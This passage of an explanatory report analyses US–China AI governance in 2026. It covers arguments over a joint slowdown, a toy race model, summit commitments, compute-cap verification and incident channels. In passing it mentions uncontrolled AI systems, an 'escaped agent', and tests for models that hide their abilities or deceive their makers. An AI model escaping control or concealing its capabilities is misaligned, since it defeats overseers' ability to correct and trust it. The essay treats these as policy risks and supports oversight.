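Trump argues that a slowdown would hand China the lead. In September, when he and Xi agreed on a way to alert each other to AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but neither Amodei nor MIRI proposes that. It works against a joint slowdown only if China would refuse or cheat. Either is quite possible, but Washington has not made an offer that would show whether China would refuse, and whether China could cheat undetected is a technical question about inspection.

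China's state-run Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a Cold War tactic. The suspicion is easy to understand, since Anthropic is based in the United States, which leads in AI and restricts China's access to chips, and a freeze could keep China in second place. The Fudan centre also treats Anthropic's proposal as part of a "safety narrative" that the company began building early on.

Chinese commentators read other American moves in the same way. Asia Times reported that some thought Washington wanted AI talks in September because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August editorial in China Daily, pointed out that a new voluntary American testing framework would exempt Chinese open-weight models, leaving American companies free to build on them. The editorial called this a contradiction, since the American government describes Chinese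 technology as a threat. A reader who accepts this account would take an American request for restraint as a sign that China is doing well and should carry on.

Beijing would have reason to reject a general pause even without the suspicion. Analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab wrote that such a pause is outside mainstream Chinese policy, which fits the official view that people can supervise AI while developing it.

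The Council on Foreign Relations article adds the practical objection that any agreement would take too long to negotiate. Anthropic has noted that the world has built systems for verifying limits on other complex technologies, but governments built them slowly. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. With Chinese open-weight models only about three months behind the best public American ones, an agreement that took six years to negotiate would cover technology that both countries had long since replaced.

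### A small model of the race

The disagreement is clearer in a two-player game in which each country either races or holds back. A country gains 4 points if it races alone, loses 4 if only the other races, and gets 0 if both make the same choice. An uncontrolled AI system does the same damage to both countries, whichever built it.

If both countries hold back, there is no chance of an uncontrolled system. If one races, the chance is 15%, and if both race, it is 20%. The second racer adds less danger than the first because one uncontrolled system is enough to do the damage. These numbers are invented to show what the answer depends on. The table gives one country's average result when the damage is 10 points and when it is 40.

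| What happens | Damage of 10 | Damage of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 2.5 | −2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −5.5 | −10 |
| Both race | −2 | −8 |

When the damage is 10, an uncontrolled system is already more than twice as bad as second place. Yet each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gets 2.5 by racing instead of 0, and if its rival races, it gets −2 instead of −5.5. Both therefore race and get −2, although both could have had 0 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Fearing an uncontrolled system more than second place isn't enough to stop them racing, because a country that holds back while its rival races is certain to come second, while an uncontrolled system is only possible.

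When the damage is 40, a 15% chance of it is an expected loss of 6 points, more than the lead is worth. A country that expects its rival to hold back should now do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing gives it −8 and holding back gives it −10. Both countries holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes about the other. At a damage of 40, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. At 30, it would need to be more than 83% sure. Above 80, it should hold back whatever it expects its rival to do, and this is roughly the situation for people who share MIRI's estimate of the danger.

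If the two countries fear the technology enough, inspection gives each the confidence to hold back. If they don't, each still does better by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so inspection helps only if each can also respond to cheating. Suppose a country starts racing as soon as it catches its rival cheating, early enough to deny the rival a lead. The rival then gets −2 if caught and 2.5 if not, so cheating loses on average if the chance of being caught is above 56%.

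Going by their public statements, both governments are closer to the middle column than the right-hand one. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted after the September summit. Chinese officials write at length about loss of control but believe they can manage it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, argues that the rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over, just as neither superpower wanted a nuclear war. He is right that they share this interest, but the players in the middle column also share it and still race.

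The game ignores the fact that a freeze at today's level would leave the United States with better models and more advanced chips. If China valued that outcome at −3 instead of 0, and feared the technology only moderately, it would prefer a race, valued at −2, and inspections would not change that. China already reasons this way about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China rejects three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. MIRI's cap partly addresses this objection, since the same low limit would apply to new models in both countries.

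### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2023. CCTV's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, gives the sequence. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI.

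Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced two commitments on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" where Beijing called it AI, and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than Beijing's "in November".

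These public statements match, and neither passage defines an incident or mentions slowing, capping or inspecting anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident line before the presidents sat down. Economic officials had already discussed early warnings at a meeting in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications.

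Most of the statements that followed described one side's hopes. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would be useful, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

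It isn't even certain that the channel works. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood it was running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement identified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate so that AI "always remains under human control". Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China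 Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific AI safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The same day, he told the other leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). The remarks don't strictly conflict, since he might accept a guardrail agreed with Xi and reject one from an international body, but he gave no example of a guardrail he would accept.

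Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also released a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk. None of them covers AI, and the declaration does not repeat the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. There appear to have been no reports by early December that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

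### Rules from elsewhere

China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and Beijing offered Shanghai as its headquarters. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, by Asia Times' count. These partners haven't necessarily joined the organisation, but the list is a fair guide to which countries support it. An organisation made up mostly of countries without frontier developers could help them get and use AI, but it could do little to limit the most powerful models unless the United States joined. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make that unlikely.

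A group organised by France produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar promises at the White House six weeks earlier, so the Paris text added little for them except the alerts.

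On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres can convene governments but can't bind them. The request fits China's stated preference for making rules through the United Nations, but it is close to what Trump had promised to oppose four days earlier.

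### How to read China's signals

MIRI thinks China is more willing to cooperate than Americans assume. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. Besides Xi's July speech on human control, it quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That year, China and the United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as international and best handled through cooperation.

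Sceptics see the Shanghai conference as a bid for influence. Ruwitch (2026), in *Who should regulate global AI?* for the American broadcaster NPR, described it as a big play by China for global leadership. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, found that both countries are promoting their own models of tech governance abroad. An American-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso teaches young people digital skills based on American technology, while a college in Suzhou teaches trainees from Indonesia and Laos about automation and the Chinese perspective on AI.

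The two readings are compatible. A government can worry about losing control of AI and also enjoy being the one that calls for rules, especially when its rival refuses to. Speeches to foreign audiences are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of worry. The technical guidance that Chinese regulators write for their own developers is better evidence, because it brings Beijing little goodwill abroad.

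But the memo supports a narrower conclusion than MIRI needs. The officials it quotes want frameworks, monitoring and a UN institution, and none of them proposes a cap on training. Zhang's stop button is for halting a system that has gone wrong, not for halting development. The memo's starkest warnings come from scientists, above all Yi Zeng, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Yi has briefed the Security Council, so his views are not marginal, but he doesn't set Chinese policy. China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it will readily discuss risks but resist limits on what it may build.

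### What inspectors would need to see

Neither country would trust the other to keep to a cap, so any cap would need verification. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. The same run would take fewer chips if they were newer, but a site of this kind is still hard to hide from satellites, electricity suppliers and the people who build it.

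MIRI's much lower cap of 10²⁴ operations is harder to enforce because about 290 H100s, which would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre, could reach it in 100 days. The draft agreement would therefore require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting them at the factory. They could record each chip as it left the production line and later check that it was where its owner had declared it to be. Chips already sold are harder to count, particularly those smuggled into China. The owners of smuggled chips would have to admit to breaking American export law. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, and it has been secretive about them.

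Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. If the agreement let people keep using existing models, inspectors would have to tell training apart from serving customers. They could examine operating logs, ask for a sample of the work to be repeated, or measure traffic between chips. Traffic is a useful sign because training a large model usually needs fast links among thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because most of the computing goes into running the model on practice tasks, which looks much like serving customers.

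Inspectors would also work close to the trained parameters of the rival's best models, which each government would see as a chance for the other to spy. Sealed meters that report only totals might solve this, but engineers from both countries would have to be satisfied that nobody had tampered with the meters.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any cap on computing power. If developers needed only a sixth as much computing each year to get the same result, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under MIRI's cap in about two and a half years. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training for this reason. Research is the hardest part to verify, though, because a few people can do a good deal of it with a whiteboard and a few chips.

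Supporters of a slowdown answer that perfect verification isn't necessary. Continuations, a technology blog, argues that self-improving AI depends on huge additions of computing capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. On the objection about trust, the blog points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either. Under their 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors outside one in Utah.

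The comparison holds better for data centres than for models. A data centre is at least as conspicuous as a missile plant. But a finished model fits on a few disks, so inspectors who arrived after training had ended could not be sure of finding every copy. To enforce an agreement, they would have to detect a forbidden model while its developer was still training it.

### Agreements that need less trust

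Some agreements are worth keeping even if the other side might cheat. An incident channel is the clearest case, because a country loses very little if its rival fails to use it. The Soviet and American governments trusted each other very little when they set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV that the company had discussed something similar for AI.

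However, the two governments can use a channel to share only what they know, and federal law doesn't generally require an American developer to tell the US government about an escaped agent. OpenAI did not inform Australia about a June break-in until 10 September. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the White House might have had nothing to report for weeks, while Chinese officials would have had to decide whether their country was under attack. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

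Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons also needs little trust, but for a different reason. Each country would want this for its own arsenal even if the other broke its word, since a false alarm could destroy both. The 2024 statement can't be verified, because neither country can inspect the other's command system. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it. CCTV's programme recounts a CNN report that an American military intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that forces were preparing to board before an officer checked. People were making the decisions throughout, but on bad information. A better agreement would cover AI in early warning and intelligence as well as the order to fire.

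The two countries could also work together against third parties, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen. Both would be victims, and neither would gain a lead by warning the other. They already cooperate against drug trafficking and online fraud. Biological weapons are probably the easiest place to begin. Hacking is harder, because each government hacks the other and wouldn't want to reveal which software flaws it knows about. Open-weight models are an awkward subject too, since limits on them would fall mainly on China's developers.

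Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, takes somewhat more trust. Either country could fairly safely share a test of whether a model hides its abilities, and both would benefit if fewer models deceived their makers. But if one shared a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid, the other might learn from it how to carry out such an attack.

These agreements would make some accidents less likely to turn into a conflict and give officials who have barely dealt with each other some practice in doing so, but they would not slow development. Supporters of a slowdown could reasonably worry that governments will sign the easy agreements and treat the subject as closed.

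### An offer neither side has made

Both governments object to a joint slowdown because of what they predict the other country would do, and neither has been willing to test its prediction. Washington could propose a cap that applied equally to new models in both countries, with inspections, and see whether Beijing refused. Beijing could say what limit on computing power it would accept. A refusal of a serious offer would be much better evidence for these predictions than more speeches.

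A smaller trial would be more realistic. Each country could declare one large data centre and let the other's inspectors count the chips there, without seeing any model. The count would have little military value, because satellites already reveal most of that information. If both countries refused even this, it would be fair to conclude that rivalry rules out a verified cap for now. If they accepted, engineers would learn how often inspectors miss deliberately hidden chips, which the argument about cheating depends on.

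The incident channel will provide evidence sooner. The case to watch for is a government warning its rival about a failure at one of its own companies before the rival finds out, since the warning would be mildly humiliating and hard to explain as a bid for influence. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that a company hadn't told its government, or that the government had decided not to use the channel.
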